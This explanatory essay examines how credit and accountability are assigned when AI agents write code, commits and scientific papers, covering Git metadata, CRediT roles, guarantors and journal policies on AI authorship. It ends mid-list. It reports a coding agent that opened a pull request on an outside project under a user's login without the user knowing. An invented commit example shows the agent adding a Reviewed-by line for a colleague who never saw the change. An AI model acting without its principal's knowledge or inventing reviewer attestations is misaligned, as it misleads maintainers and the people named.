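# Attributing accountability when AI agents author code, commits and documents

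## What attribution and accountability mean, and what a commit records

Attribution is a record of who or what produced a piece of work. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain that work, correct it and bear the consequences. For most of what people write, a single name identifies both the author and the person accountable. Whoever signs a letter, a research paper or a piece of software has usually written it, and readers know whom to ask about it.

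AI agents have weakened that connection. An agent here means an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, which can include editing files and saving them to a project's permanent history. Agents now write code, draft scientific papers and prepare court filings, and the result often goes out under the name of a person who may have checked all, some or none of it. Software is a good place to begin because programmers keep an unusually detailed record of who changed what, and agents now write entries in that record.

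### One contribution, three questions

On January 25, 2026, the maintainers of Gastown, an open-source program for running several coding agents at once, accepted 338 new lines of Go code across six files that added a dark colour scheme. The lines came from the account of a developer known as kody-w on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) reports that kody-w wrote none of them. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, did all the work, using login details already on kody-w's computer. *My AI Contributed to Open Source Without Telling Me* (kody-w, 2026) says that kody-w found out weeks later, when someone on GitHub complimented the dark mode.

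This account comes from one person, kody-w, who never established what triggered the agent. kody-w also misdates the agent's copy of Gastown to January 26, a day after the maintainers accepted a change that the agent must have prepared in that copy. Neither problem affects the puzzle about names.

Claude Code wrote the feature, the tests and the accompanying description, but kody-w got the credit. Kody-w's name and picture now appear in Gastown's list of contributors, and kody-w's public activity chart, which recruiters sometimes look at, shows a contribution in Go. It is much harder to say who is accountable if the code is wrong. A user with a broken terminal would find kody-w's name on the change and write to kody-w, who works mainly in Python, had never downloaded Gastown's code and did not know about the change until the compliment came. The maintainers had reviewed the change, though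 kody-w supposes they trusted it partly because they saw an established human account behind it.

kody-w concludes that nobody did anything wrong: not the maintainers, not the tool, not its user. As a verdict on blame that is defensible. It does little for the user with the broken terminal, who needs somebody to take up the problem whether or not anybody is at fault.

Credit is the recognition that others give for work, from a thank-you to a job offer. Legal liability is narrower than accountability because it covers only obligations that a court can enforce, such as paying damages. Disclosure is a statement that somebody used AI, with or without details of how. *Commit messages for AI-assisted code*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, includes a detailed example in which the contributor states that the AI drafted a function's signature and connection logic and that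 a person wrote the error handling by hand.

Each of these can occur without the others. The description of the Gastown change included the words "Generated with Claude Code", which was honest disclosure, but nobody was prepared to answer for the change. If kody-w had instead read every line before submitting it and deleted those words, Gastown would have had an accountable contributor but no disclosure. kody-w received credit without doing any work, while the maintainers would have had to deal with a faulty feature that they had neither written nor received credit for. Open-source licences commonly disclaim liability, so the user with the broken terminal probably couldn't sue anyone but would still expect a reply. A company, by contrast, may owe a customer damages for faulty code that nobody on its staff can explain. Attribution can also be accurate when no person is accountable, as when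 the only name on a piece of work is that of the program that made it.

### What Git stores

Most software projects keep their history with Git, a version-control program. A project's files and their history make up a repository. To save a set of changes, developers make a commit, which stays in the history with names, dates and an explanation. Git's data model documentation lists five things that every commit must contain: the state of all the project's files, the ID of the previous commit (the first commit has none, and a commit that joins two lines of work has at least two), an author, a committer and a message. Git computes the commit's own ID from these contents with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output changes if even one character of the input does. Editing a commit therefore creates a new commit with a different ID, which replaces the old one.

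This makes a wrong attribution hard to correct. If Gastown's maintainers wanted to remove kody-w's name from the dark mode commit, they would have to replace that commit and every commit that builds on it, because each one contains the ID of its predecessor.

Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for instance, an outsider sends a change to a project and a core member adds it to the repository. Git's ordinary history listing shows only the author, while its "full" format also shows the committer. Neither field records the fact that matters most in the Gastown case, which is that a program made the commit while logged in as a person. Git took both names from the settings on kody-w's machine, so both were kody-w's.

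Both fields are also free text. Git's manual describes personal names as a convention, requires no particular form, and adds that the name has no effect on authentication. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* shows how anyone can use two short commands to put the name and email address of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, on their own commit. Dates are just as easy to set. GitHub checks the login of whoever uploads a commit, but Claude Code had kody-w's login, so it passed. GitHub then uses the email address in the commit, which anyone can type, to decide whose profile to link and therefore who gets the credit.

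Outsiders cannot normally write to a project's repository directly. They make their own copy of it (a fork), start a separate line of work there (a branch), commit their changes, upload them and open a pull request, which is a request on GitHub for the maintainers to accept the changes. The maintainers read the code, perhaps run the tests, and merge it if they are satisfied. *Claude Code Can Fork, Branch, Write Go, Test, and Submit PRs* (kody-w, 2026) goes through these steps for the Gastown change and finds that the process worked as designed. It did work as a check on code, but it has no step where anyone asks whether the account's owner knows about the pull request.

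The words "Generated with Claude Code" appeared in the description of the pull request, which is stored on GitHub. Someone who later downloads the repository with Git gets the commits but usually not the page where the maintainers discussed them. A statement that needs to stay with the code therefore has to go in the commit message, usually as a trailer. A trailer is a structured line at the end of the message, with a key, a colon and a value, that software can find and extract. Common keys include Reviewed-by, Co-authored-by and Signed-off-by. Contributors to the Linux kernel, for example, use Signed-off-by to certify their right to submit a change under the Developer Certificate of Origin, but Git's manual warns that the meaning of a sign-off depends on the project.

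Git accepts any key and any value in a trailer. Its manual page on trailers includes an example command that adds a Signed-off-by line to any message that lacks one, using the name in the computer's settings. A script may therefore have added a line that reads like a personal promise.

### A commit, line by line

The commit below is invented, but it follows the format Git uses to store real ones. Ana Ruiz told Claude Code to fix a fault in her company's invoices and commit the result. She has not looked at the change yet.

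```
tree 7d2c0b9e4f6a18c35e90d7b2146fa83c5b1e9d04
parent a3f05c6e91d84b27ec3f7a1058b6d2c904e7f18b
author Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1794216600 +0000
committer Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com> 1794216600 +0000

Fix rounding error in invoice totals

Round each item to whole cents before adding, so that
the total matches the sum the customer sees.

Reviewed-by: Ben Okafor <ben@example.com>
Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
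```

The long number after each address is the time in seconds since the start of 1970. It represents 9:30 a.m. on November 9, 2026.

| Line | Who or what wrote it | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| tree | Git, from the project's files | The hash: other files would give another ID |
| parent | Git, from the previous commit | The hash: the ID fits only that commit |
| author | Git, from the settings and clock of Ruiz's computer | Nothing |
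| committer | Git, from the same settings and clock | Nothing |
| Title and explanation | Claude Code | Nothing in Git, though a reviewer may compare them with the code |
| Reviewed-by | Claude Code | Nothing: Okafor may never have seen the change |
| Co-Authored-By | Claude Code, by default | Nothing: Ruiz could switch the line off, or type it by hand |

The hash covers the names, so nobody can later change "Ana Ruiz" to another name without changing the commit's ID. It doesn't show whether the name was correct when it was recorded. An optional cryptographic signature can prove that whoever made the commit held a certain key, but Ruiz's commit has no signature.

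The commit's last line identifies the tool accurately, but a reader can't tell from it whether the person named above it wrote most of the code or only asked for it. VelvetShark's *How to stop Claude Code from adding itself as co-author* explains that Claude Code adds such a line to each commit it helps make, naming the model that did the work. kody-w objects that "co-authored" implies two parties working together, when only one was working in the Gastown case. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, another unofficial draft, allows the same line as a record of where code came from, but not as a legal claim about authorship.

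A commit's header can reveal little about how the change was made. Sasha Levin, a Linux kernel developer, told Claude Code in two short sentences to correct "dont" to "don't" in a documentation file and commit the result. *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (Levin, 2025) reproduces the commit without manual edits. The sender line has Levin's name and kernel.org address, exactly as it would if Levin had made the correction by hand.

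### Agents and the names they work under

Levin was the principal in that exchange, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Programmers who use code completion, by contrast, accept or reject the lines their tool proposes and make the commit themselves. *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code* (2026) describes a developer working in much the same way, pasting in or adapting a model's suggestions, committing only when happy with the code, and therefore knowing exactly which lines came from the model. Readers who see that developer's name in the author field are right to assume that the developer has read and approved the code. When an agent commits by itself, the principal's name can be on the code before the principal has read any of it.

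Plenty of work falls between these two, and programmers disagree about what to call it. hughsie and ebassi, two developers on a social network for kernel programmers, argued over a patch that hughsie had requested from an agent, reviewed and probably tidied up. hughsie hesitated to claim authorship of something an agent had written. ebassi replied that anyone who reviews and commits a patch is its author, since an agent is not a person and so cannot be an author. This is a good argument about accountability, because hughsie had vouched for the patch and could explain it, while the agent could bear no consequences. It is less convincing as an account of who did the work, because reviewing a patch is not the same as writing it.

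An agent that works under its principal's name creates a shared identity, meaning an account or set of credentials that several actors use. Poehnelt notes in *Agent Identity for Git Commits* that agents use a person's Git identity by default, which makes human and agent commits hard to tell apart. *External Publication* describes a case in which a batch of stray branches appeared under its author's name in the repository of Mesa, a graphics project. A colleague wrote to the author, wondering whether someone had broken into the account. No one had; the author had been working on the branches locally, with Gastown and Claude, and had not meant to publish any of them. The colleague could not tell from the name whether the branches came from a person, that person's agents or an intruder.

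The obvious remedy is to name the agent in the commit. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) recommends this for changes that the user did not come up with, and gives settings that put "Claude Code" in both the author and committer fields, with a no-reply address at Anthropic. This makes the attribution honest, but it creates a placeholder identity, which is a name or address that doesn't lead to anyone who can answer for the change. Tietze therefore suggests that users add their own names in a Co-authored-by or Reviewed-by trailer so that their teams know who is responsible.

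An agent's name in the author field does less harm when a person has clearly taken charge of the work. *First Commits*, a post in the voice of an AI that writes code for the file system bcachefs, describes three commits, totaling about 900 lines, under the AI's name and address. Kent, the project's maintainer, reviewed the code and objected to part of the design. Anyone who finds a fault in the code can take it to him, although the author field alone does not identify him.

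## Contributor roles and the guarantor in scientific journals

Scientific journals had trouble assigning credit and responsibility long before AI agents existed. A byline, the list of authors under a paper's title, gives people credit and shows readers who is responsible for the results. But as medical papers gained more authors, each more specialised, some people on the byline had done very little of the work and few could explain all of it. Some editors therefore wanted to separate credit from responsibility by listing what each person did and naming someone to answer for the whole paper.

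### Honorary and ghost authors

An honorary author is named on a paper without having contributed enough to deserve it, while a ghost author contributed substantially but is not named. Pruschak and Hopp (2022), in *And the credit goes to …*, describe some of the motives. Senior scientists may demand a place on a paper in return for jobs or funding, and a team may invite a famous researcher because the name improves the chance of publication. A drug company may pay a freelance writer and omit the writer's name to hide the payment. By these definitions, kody-w was an honorary author of Gastown's dark mode, and Claude Code would have been its ghost author if a line in the pull request had not mentioned it.

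Honorary authorship can cause problems when somebody questions a paper. *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?* (Leash, 1997) recalls John Darsee and Robert Slutsky, whose frauds medical journals discussed at length in the 1980s. Their fraudulent papers carried the names of colleagues who had little or no part in the research, and those names made the papers easier to publish. Some of these colleagues gladly took credit but disowned the papers once doubts arose. In 1985 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules hundreds of journals follow, drew up criteria for authorship, partly to stop honorary authorship.

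Honorary and ghost authorship persisted. *Inappropriate authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (2012), a note from EASE, an association of science editors, summarises a survey of six leading general medical journals. Honorary or ghost authors contributed to 29.1% of articles from 1996 and 21% of articles from 2008. In *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences*, Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues (2024) combined 19 surveys that asked researchers about one particular paper of theirs. 26% of researchers said yes when asked simply whether any co-author had done too little to deserve a place, compared with 18% when the question referred to ICMJE's criteria. Other surveys asked whether any co-author had only done tasks such as obtaining funding or recruiting patients, which do not qualify anyone for authorship. Based on their answers, 51% of researchers had an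 honorary co-author.

The surveys were of low quality, and in all but two, fewer than half of the researchers replied, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But the gap between 18% and 51% is hard to dismiss. Many researchers apparently don't notice an honorary author until someone asks what that person did.

Ghost authors are harder to count because the people who would have to report them are often the ones who left them out. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared the published papers from 44 clinical trials with the plans that drug companies had filed with ethics committees in Copenhagen. It counted a ghost author wherever someone had written the plan, analysed the data or written the manuscript but was not named in the paper, even in the acknowledgements. Of the 44 papers, 33 (75%) had ghost authors, and in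 31 trials these were statisticians. Two earlier surveys that relied on authors' own reports had found rates of 13% and 11%, but they covered other kinds of article, including editorials and reviews, so part of the gap may reflect the sample and not the method. In most of the 44 trials, a reader with a question about the statistics could not have known from the paper whom to ask.

### Contributors and guarantors

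Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, concluded that better rules for authors would not be enough. He proposed an alternative at a conference in Nottingham in 1996 and set it out in *When Authorship Fails* (Rennie, Yank and Emanuel, 1997). The paper starts from the premise that publication depends on trust, which requires somebody to be accountable for what a paper states. Authorship met that need when papers had one author. As the number of authors grew and their work became more specialised, it became less clear who deserved credit, and even less clear who was responsible. Readers cannot judge either unless they know what each person did.

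They therefore proposed dropping the word "author". Everyone who took part would be a contributor, and the paper would state what each person did. Some contributors would also be guarantors of the whole work. Guarantors have contributed substantially, they "organise, oversee, and double check", and they must be prepared to answer for every part of the paper before and after publication.

The proposal's list of contributions would require an honorary author to claim a specific contribution in print, where colleagues could see that it was false. It would also give a statistician a place on the list without having to meet the full test for authorship. The guarantor was meant to prevent coauthors from disowning a paper, as Darsee's colleagues did. A list of contributions alone would not have stopped them, since each could truthfully have pointed to some small part and denied responsibility for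 the rest.

Other editors liked the idea of contributors better than the idea of guarantors. *The Lancet* adopted contributors without guarantors. The *BMJ* offered both to authors who wanted them, and its editor explained why in *Authorship is dying* (Smith, 1997). Smith agreed that at least one person must take overall responsibility, because in too many cases of fraud nobody had. But he doubted that one person could double-check a study that combined molecular biology, statistics and economics. He also asked whether a guarantor needed to have contributed much, and suggested that the person who hired the researchers might do it, as a government minister answers for a department.

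Rennie's guarantor has checked the work, which should catch some errors before publication, whereas Smith's may know little about the details but at least gives readers someone to contact afterwards.

A 2020 case illustrates the difference. *The Lancet* published a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19 patients, using data from the company Surgisphere. Sapan Desai, who founded and ran the company, was one of the four authors. As For Better Science (2020) pointed out, the paper stated that the corresponding author, Mandeep Mehra, and another author, Amit Patel, "had full access to all the data in the study". When outsiders questioned the data, Surgisphere would not release them to an independent auditor. The Scientist reported that all the authors except Desai then asked the journal to retract the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".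 Mehra also wrote to withdraw a second paper, in another journal, that used Surgisphere's data. His letter, quoted in The Hospitalist, explained that not all the authors had had access to the raw data.

Mehra answered for the work in a statement to ThePrint, in which he said he had not done enough to make sure the data source was suitable, and apologised. So *The Lancet* had someone who would help withdraw the paper, which is roughly what Smith had in mind. It did not have the double-checking that Rennie's definition calls for, and readers could not have known that from the statement about access.

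### ICMJE's four criteria

ICMJE kept authors. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* now sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

1. a substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content;
3. final approval of the version that the journal will publish;
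4. agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

The first two ICMJE criteria for authorship describe work. The third is a decision to approve the final version, and the fourth, added in 2013, is a promise to be accountable for the paper. Chatbots fail the fourth criterion because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. A person who only obtained the funding, provided general supervision of the group or proofread the text belongs in the acknowledgements.

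Read strictly, the fourth criterion makes every author a kind of guarantor, though with a weaker duty than Rennie's. An author must be able to say which colleague is responsible for the statistics, for example, and ensure that questions about them are answered, but need not have checked them. When twelve people share this duty equally, each can easily leave it to the others. For this reason, *Authorship Matrix*, a proposal for measuring contributions, recommends that a paper with about five authors or fewer name a single guarantor.

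ICMJE singles out one person, the corresponding author, who deals with the journal and should remain available after publication to respond to critics. This gives readers an address that somebody is supposed to monitor, which placeholder identities in Git do not provide. However, the corresponding author does not vouch for the paper in that role.

Many researchers barely know ICMJE's authorship criteria. Qussini, Hammoudeh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding of Authorship Guidelines and the Frequency of Authorship Misuse*, surveyed researchers at Qatar's main healthcare provider. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of the criteria, and the rest had heard of them but didn't know their content. About 70% had come across honorary authorship at least once. Only 9% of the researchers replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest, but even among those who cared enough to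 answer, none ticked "very familiar".

### CRediT and its 14 roles

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, introduced in 2014, gave Rennie's contributors a common vocabulary. Before then, the format of contribution lists had varied from journal to journal. According to Science Editor's *CRT = Contributor Roles Taxonomy*, CRediT came out of a 2012 workshop that the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, and Harvard University held for researchers, funders and publishers who wanted a better system. It has 14 roles, including Conceptualization, Software and two kinds of writing. One person can have several roles, several people can share one, and a project need not use them all.

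Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)*, report that CRediT became a formal American standard (ANSI/NISO) in 2022. In 2024, 22.5% of the research articles, preprints and conference papers in a large database used it. Some publishers, such as PLOS, require it and collect the roles as structured data. Many others only print the roles in a paragraph at the end of the paper, where indexing services don't pick them up.

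Hosseini and colleagues, who all sit on the committee that maintains CRediT, repeat the official warning that it is "NOT intended to define what constitutes authorship". Someone who raised the money for a study can claim the Funding acquisition role and still fail ICMJE's test for authorship. CRediT's 14 roles cover everything in ICMJE's first two criteria, but none covers approving the final version or agreeing to be accountable.

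The contribution statement in Hosseini and colleagues' own paper is typical. All five authors claim both writing roles, and four claim Validation. A reader who found an error would learn from the statement that four people had checked the paper, but not which of them had checked the part with the error. The paper does give Hosseini's address for correspondence, as papers did long before CRediT.

### Authorship disputes at the NIH

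*Using the contributor role taxonomy (CRediT) as a tool in resolving authorship disputes* (Partin and Hosseini, 2025) describes how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, handles authorship disputes among researchers in its own laboratories. These disputes arise roughly a dozen times a year.

The researchers first try to settle the dispute among themselves, with optional help from colleagues or an ombuds office. This stage normally lasts no more than three months, and any of them can end it sooner by emailing the research integrity officer. A neutral fact-finder then gives the disputants a spreadsheet that defines all 14 roles and has a column for notes. Each disputant fills in what every researcher on the paper did. This is often the first time they have described the work in the same terms. The roles that tend to matter most are Conceptualization,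 Investigation, Project administration, Supervision and the writing of the first draft.

A second spreadsheet lists every figure in the paper. The researchers in the dispute enter who collected, analysed and interpreted the data behind each figure, and sometimes when. Dates help when, for instance, a researcher designed the experiments but left before others produced most of the results. The fact-finder can compare the answers with laboratory records, drafts and emails. A senior official, usually the institute's scientific director, makes a binding decision on who is listed as an author and in what order. Researchers can appeal, but if they ignore the outcome, the NIH may ask the journal to correct or retract the paper.

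About half of the disputes go to this formal process, and the NIH settles about 75% of all disputes within a few months. Partin and Hosseini believe that CRediT helps by giving people a common vocabulary and reducing misunderstandings. That is plausible, but their article describes the practice without testing it. They give no figures for disputes without CRediT, and the 75% includes disputes that researchers settled informally. An official's power to impose a decision may well do more to settle disputes than CRediT does. Partin works in the NIH office that runs the laboratories, and Hosseini helps to govern CRediT. They suggest that future research should measure its effect.

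CRediT describes each contributor's role, and a person with authority decides what follows from that description. Partin and Hosseini acknowledge that the taxonomy is of limited use for determining who is responsible for a paper's overall integrity. Supervision comes closest, but no guidance or shared custom settles who should get that role, and groups understand it differently.

### What a list of roles leaves out

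Critics of CRediT most often complain that it does not measure how much each person did. Someone who collected data for two years and someone who helped for an afternoon can both claim the Investigation role. Counting roles does not help, since a person with five minor roles may have contributed less than a person with one. ICMJE likewise says that contribution lists in general leave open how much work, and of what quality, makes someone an author.

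Some researchers have tried to quantify contributions. *A point-based system to determine authorship eligibility in a large clinical trial* describes how the organisers of the ISCHEMIA trial used points to decide who was eligible for authorship. Partin and Hosseini consider a general scoring scheme unworkable because the value of a contribution depends on its context. For example, an experienced scientist may need only an hour to design a method that nobody else on the team could have designed. As a compromise, their figure-by-figure spreadsheet gives a rough idea of the extent of each contribution and leaves a person to judge its value.

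This dispute matters much more for credit than for accountability. A person who wrote 5% of a program can answer for all of it after checking the rest and agreeing to do so. The person who wrote the other 95% may have left the company and no longer be available to answer for it.

Self-reporting is a more serious weakness. Journals generally print whatever roles the authors submit, and ICMJE states that arbitrating between authors is not the editors' role. A team willing to list a professor as an honorary author can also credit the professor with Supervision. In a dispute, the NIH asks every disputant about every contributor and then checks the records, but few papers are disputed. For the rest, the best defence is that a specific false claim is riskier than a vague one. The surveys of honorary authorship partly support this, since questions about tasks revealed far more of it than questions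 about who deserved to be an author.

CRediT also lacks some roles. *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing* finds the 14 categories broadly reasonable but says they omit several roles that matter in drug research, such as starting the project, owning the data and marketing the product. A company could do all of these without appearing anywhere in the list. Hosseini and colleagues accept that the roles need an update and mention AI among the changes since 2015. They reply that every discipline wants different additions, that a longer list would be harder to use across disciplines, and that the committee lacks the money and staff for a revision. The lack of money and staff is probably decisive for now. But a guarantor would be useful in every discipline, so the argument against specialised additions does not really apply to it.

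### Roles in an agent's pull request

Software developers could use the same vocabulary for an agent's work. Suppose that Ana Ruiz, the invented programmer whose company had a rounding fault in its invoices, asks for a little more this time. Customers have complained that their totals are a cent out, so she tells Claude Code to find the cause, fix it and open a pull request. The agent sorts through a year of invoices, reproduces the fault, chooses a new rounding rule, writes the code and its tests, and recalculates the old invoices as a check. Her colleague Ben Okafor improves the wording of the pull request's description and merges the change. Neither Ruiz nor Okafor reads the code closely.

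The table applies all 14 roles to this pull request, with CRediT's definitions in shortened form.

| Role | What it covers | Who did it here |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall aims | Ruiz, who decided that the totals needed fixing |
| Data curation | Cleaning, labelling and keeping data | Claude Code, which sorted the invoices |
| Formal analysis | Statistical or computational analysis | Claude Code, which worked out when totals went wrong |
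| Funding acquisition | Obtaining the money | Ruiz's manager, who got a budget for the agent |
| Investigation | Running experiments, collecting evidence | Claude Code, which reproduced the fault |
| Methodology | Designing methods and models | Claude Code, which chose the rounding rule |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating the work | Ruiz, though Claude Code planned the steps |
| Resources | Providing materials, computers and tools | The company |
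| Software | Writing and testing code | Claude Code |
| Supervision | Oversight and leadership | Ruiz, who gave the instruction |
| Validation | Checking that the results hold up | Claude Code, which recalculated the invoices |
| Visualization | Charts and other displays | Nobody |
| Writing – original draft | The first version of the text | Claude Code, which wrote the description |
| Writing – review & editing | Comments and revisions | Okafor |

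Claude Code fills seven of the 14 roles. It could also have drawn a chart or edited the description, and it would have had a claim to Conceptualization if it had noticed the fault without a request from Ruiz. The list of roles describes the work much better than "Co-Authored-By: Claude". A reader can see that the agent chose the rounding rule and was the only one to check the result, which is a good reason to look at the code again.

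Suppose that one customer's contract requires the company to add up the exact amounts and round only the total. The new rule overcharges that customer, who complains. The table lists Claude Code under Methodology, Software and Validation, but Claude Code cannot refund anyone or lose its job. Each person in the table has an excuse, even though the table is accurate. Okafor can say that he only edited the description. The manager only arranged the budget. Ruiz has Supervision and Project administration, which CRediT defines as responsibility for planning and carrying out the work. She can say that she passed on a complaint, left the method to the agent and relied on Okafor to review the result.

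### Adding a guarantor

Adding the line "Guarantor: Ana Ruiz" leaves the table's entries unchanged, so Claude Code keeps its seven roles and any credit that comes with them. But Ruiz is now responsible for responding to the customer's complaint. She has agreed to explain the rounding rule, to correct or withdraw it, and to answer to her employer if she should have caught the mistake. The agent's choice of the rule and Okafor's approval no longer count as excuses.

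The line should also affect what Ruiz does before anyone merges the change. Under Rennie and colleagues' definition she has to double-check the work, so she would read the code, run the tests herself and perhaps ask the sales department whether any contracts have their own rules. That could easily take longer than the agent took to write the fix, which is reasonable for a change to invoices. If Ruiz's agents open fifty pull requests a day, she cannot check each one this way, and Smith's version becomes the realistic choice. Ruiz would then answer as a minister does, for the tests, the reviewers and the limits on what agents may touch, without having read all the code. The customer gets a reply under both versions, but only Rennie and colleagues' version offers much chance of finding the mistake before the invoice goes out. A company that asks for guarantors should therefore specify which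 kind it wants.

The line alone proves nothing. Claude Code could add it unasked, just as it added a Reviewed-by line with Okafor's name to Ruiz's earlier commit. Ruiz could also sign without looking because the agent reported that the invoices now add up. She would then be vouching for data she had not examined, as Surgisphere's co-authors did. The promise is meaningful if Ruiz makes it herself, can inspect the code and the invoices, and has an employer who will hold her to it.

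An open-source project has no such power over a stranger. Gastown's maintainers could not have disciplined kody-w over a faulty dark mode. But they could have refused to merge the pull request until kody-w agreed to act as guarantor, and made that request through a channel where the agent could not reply. kody-w would then have heard about the pull request before the maintainers merged it.

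## AI systems named as authors of papers

Soon after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, scientific journals had to decide whether a program could be an author. By late January 2023, Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) had counted at least four papers that credited ChatGPT as a co-author. The story's references list an article in *Nurse Education in Practice* by S. O'Connor and ChatGPT, in that order, and one in *Oncoscience* that put ChatGPT ahead of its human author. The other two were preprints, posted online before journal review, and one of these gave its first author as "GPT", the family of models behind ChatGPT.

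Editors objected at once. Mind Matters (2023) quotes Magdalena Skipper, editor-in-chief of *Nature*, as saying that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work" and that nobody can effectively apply this accountability to language models. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, said the journals would not list an AI as an author and might treat AI-written text without proper citation as plagiarism.

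On February 13, 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, took the same position. COPE (2023) reasoned that AI tools "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". It added that because the tools are not legal entities, they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The human authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including any part a tool produced.

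### The rules now in force

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that papers should not name a chatbot or similar tool as an author because such tools "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work", so "humans are responsible for any submitted material" that AI helped to produce. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells authors not to cite an AI as an author.

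ICMJE requires authors to disclose AI use in both the cover letter and the paper. Authors should describe help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data, analysis or figures in the methods section. Failing to disclose AI use can sometimes count as misconduct. Retraction Watch reports in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE now recommends retracting papers for undisclosed AI involvement or when nobody can verify who wrote them.

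Journals outside medicine have adopted similar rules. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the December 2025 policy of the philosophy journal *Ethics*: "AI tools cannot author or even co-author a submission." Authors must take "full moral and legal responsibility", including for their arguments and any sources they fail to cite. The editors may ban anyone who breaks the policy from submitting to the journal or reviewing for it.

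### Does the argument hold?

COPE and ICMJE rely on an argument with two premises:

1. An author must be able to answer for the work.
2. An AI system cannot answer for any work.
3. Therefore, an AI system cannot be an author.

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects the first premise. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2025), he accepts that an AI cannot answer for a paper but denies that this rules it out as an author. According to Mirończuk's summary in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), Levy's reason is that human authors in highly collaborative research often cannot answer for the whole paper either. A geneticist may be unable to defend the statistics in her paper, and the co-authors on the Surgisphere papers could not vouch for the data. If journals accept such people as authors, they need some other reason to exclude an AI.

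One response, which Levy considers, is to hold each author responsible only for their own contribution. The Ethics Blog, commenting on the debate Levy started, interprets ICMJE's fourth criterion similarly. On its reading, co-authors must answer for the part they can judge and pursue any suspicions about the rest, which the geneticist can do.

Whether an AI can answer for a paper depends on what "answer for" means. Bioethics Today's *Editors' Statement on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Technologies* grants that an AI might be able to explain how an article came about, but holds that it lacks moral responsibility, which only persons can have. The editors acknowledge that this may look like settling the question by definition.

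Mo (2026) gives a more practical reason in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*. Scientists can usually rely on a colleague's explanation because the colleague would lose credibility, or even a career, by giving false ones. An agent's explanation may not match how it reached a result, and the agent faces no penalty if the explanation is wrong. The journal *Ethics* can ban a dishonest philosopher, but banning a model would penalize every philosopher who uses it, most of whom did nothing wrong.

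The second premise is therefore sound for current systems, even if one has no settled view on machine morality. The argument works if the first premise requires authors to answer only for their own part and to pursue doubts about the rest. But it only shows that an AI should not be on a list of people who answer for a paper. Readers may also want to know who or what did the work, and a byline with only human names can mislead them about that.

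### Credit for the machine's share

Monperrus, Baudry and Vidal (2025), in *Project Rachel*, point out that under most publishers' policies an AI cannot be an author "even if it does 99% of the work". The people who did the other 1% then appear to have done all the work. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay (2025), in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics*, worry about how this affects research statistics, which use the names on a paper as evidence of who contributed to it and who worked with whom.

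Monperrus and colleagues compare undisclosed AI writing to ghost authorship and call the two violations identical. This is fair as far as credit is concerned, but the two differ in accountability. If a paper had named its human ghost author, such as a statistician, readers could have questioned her. Naming a model gives readers nobody to question, though it does tell them which parts to check more carefully.

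Some scholars would give AI partial credit. Lepori and colleagues describe a survey by Formosa and others of members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree. Respondents thought that help from either an AI or a person reduced a writer's credibility and should be fully disclosed, but they considered a human helper more deserving of credit than an AI. Formosa and colleagues concluded that authorship should come in degrees and that some AI contributions might qualify. In *Doing ethics with AI*, Earp (2025) explores whether a language model could play a role like that of a "junior author". Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, allows in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that Earp and others may be right that AI will force journals to split authorship into its components.

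A model arguably has no use for credit. ICMJE notes that authorship has academic, social and financial implications, which matter to people with careers. A model has no career, though its maker could use its publication list in advertising. Partial authorship would also list a model, which cannot answer for the work, where readers look for someone who can.

This is a good reply to the proposal for a junior author, but it does not justify leaving the AI's work out of the paper. Mo suggests keeping the byline as it is and describing the AI's work in standard categories, such as experimental design or data analysis, along with the model's version and settings. Papers would also name the human responsible for verifying each contribution. A reader who doubted the analysis would then know that an AI had produced it and whom to ask about it.

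### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on October 22, 2025, required papers to list AI as an author. Its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argued that this was needed because existing rules encourage researchers to hide or play down what AI contributed. The conference told participants that the agent should be the main contributor, "akin to a sole first author", and should do the coding, figures and writing. People could advise the agent and check its output, and had to document what they did.

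*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper, and a human expert then reviewed the 79 with the highest scores. The organisers accepted 48, all with an AI as first author.

For each of four stages, from hypothesis to writing, authors had to place the AI's share in one of four bands:

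- A: people did at least 95% of the work.
- B: people did 50–95%.
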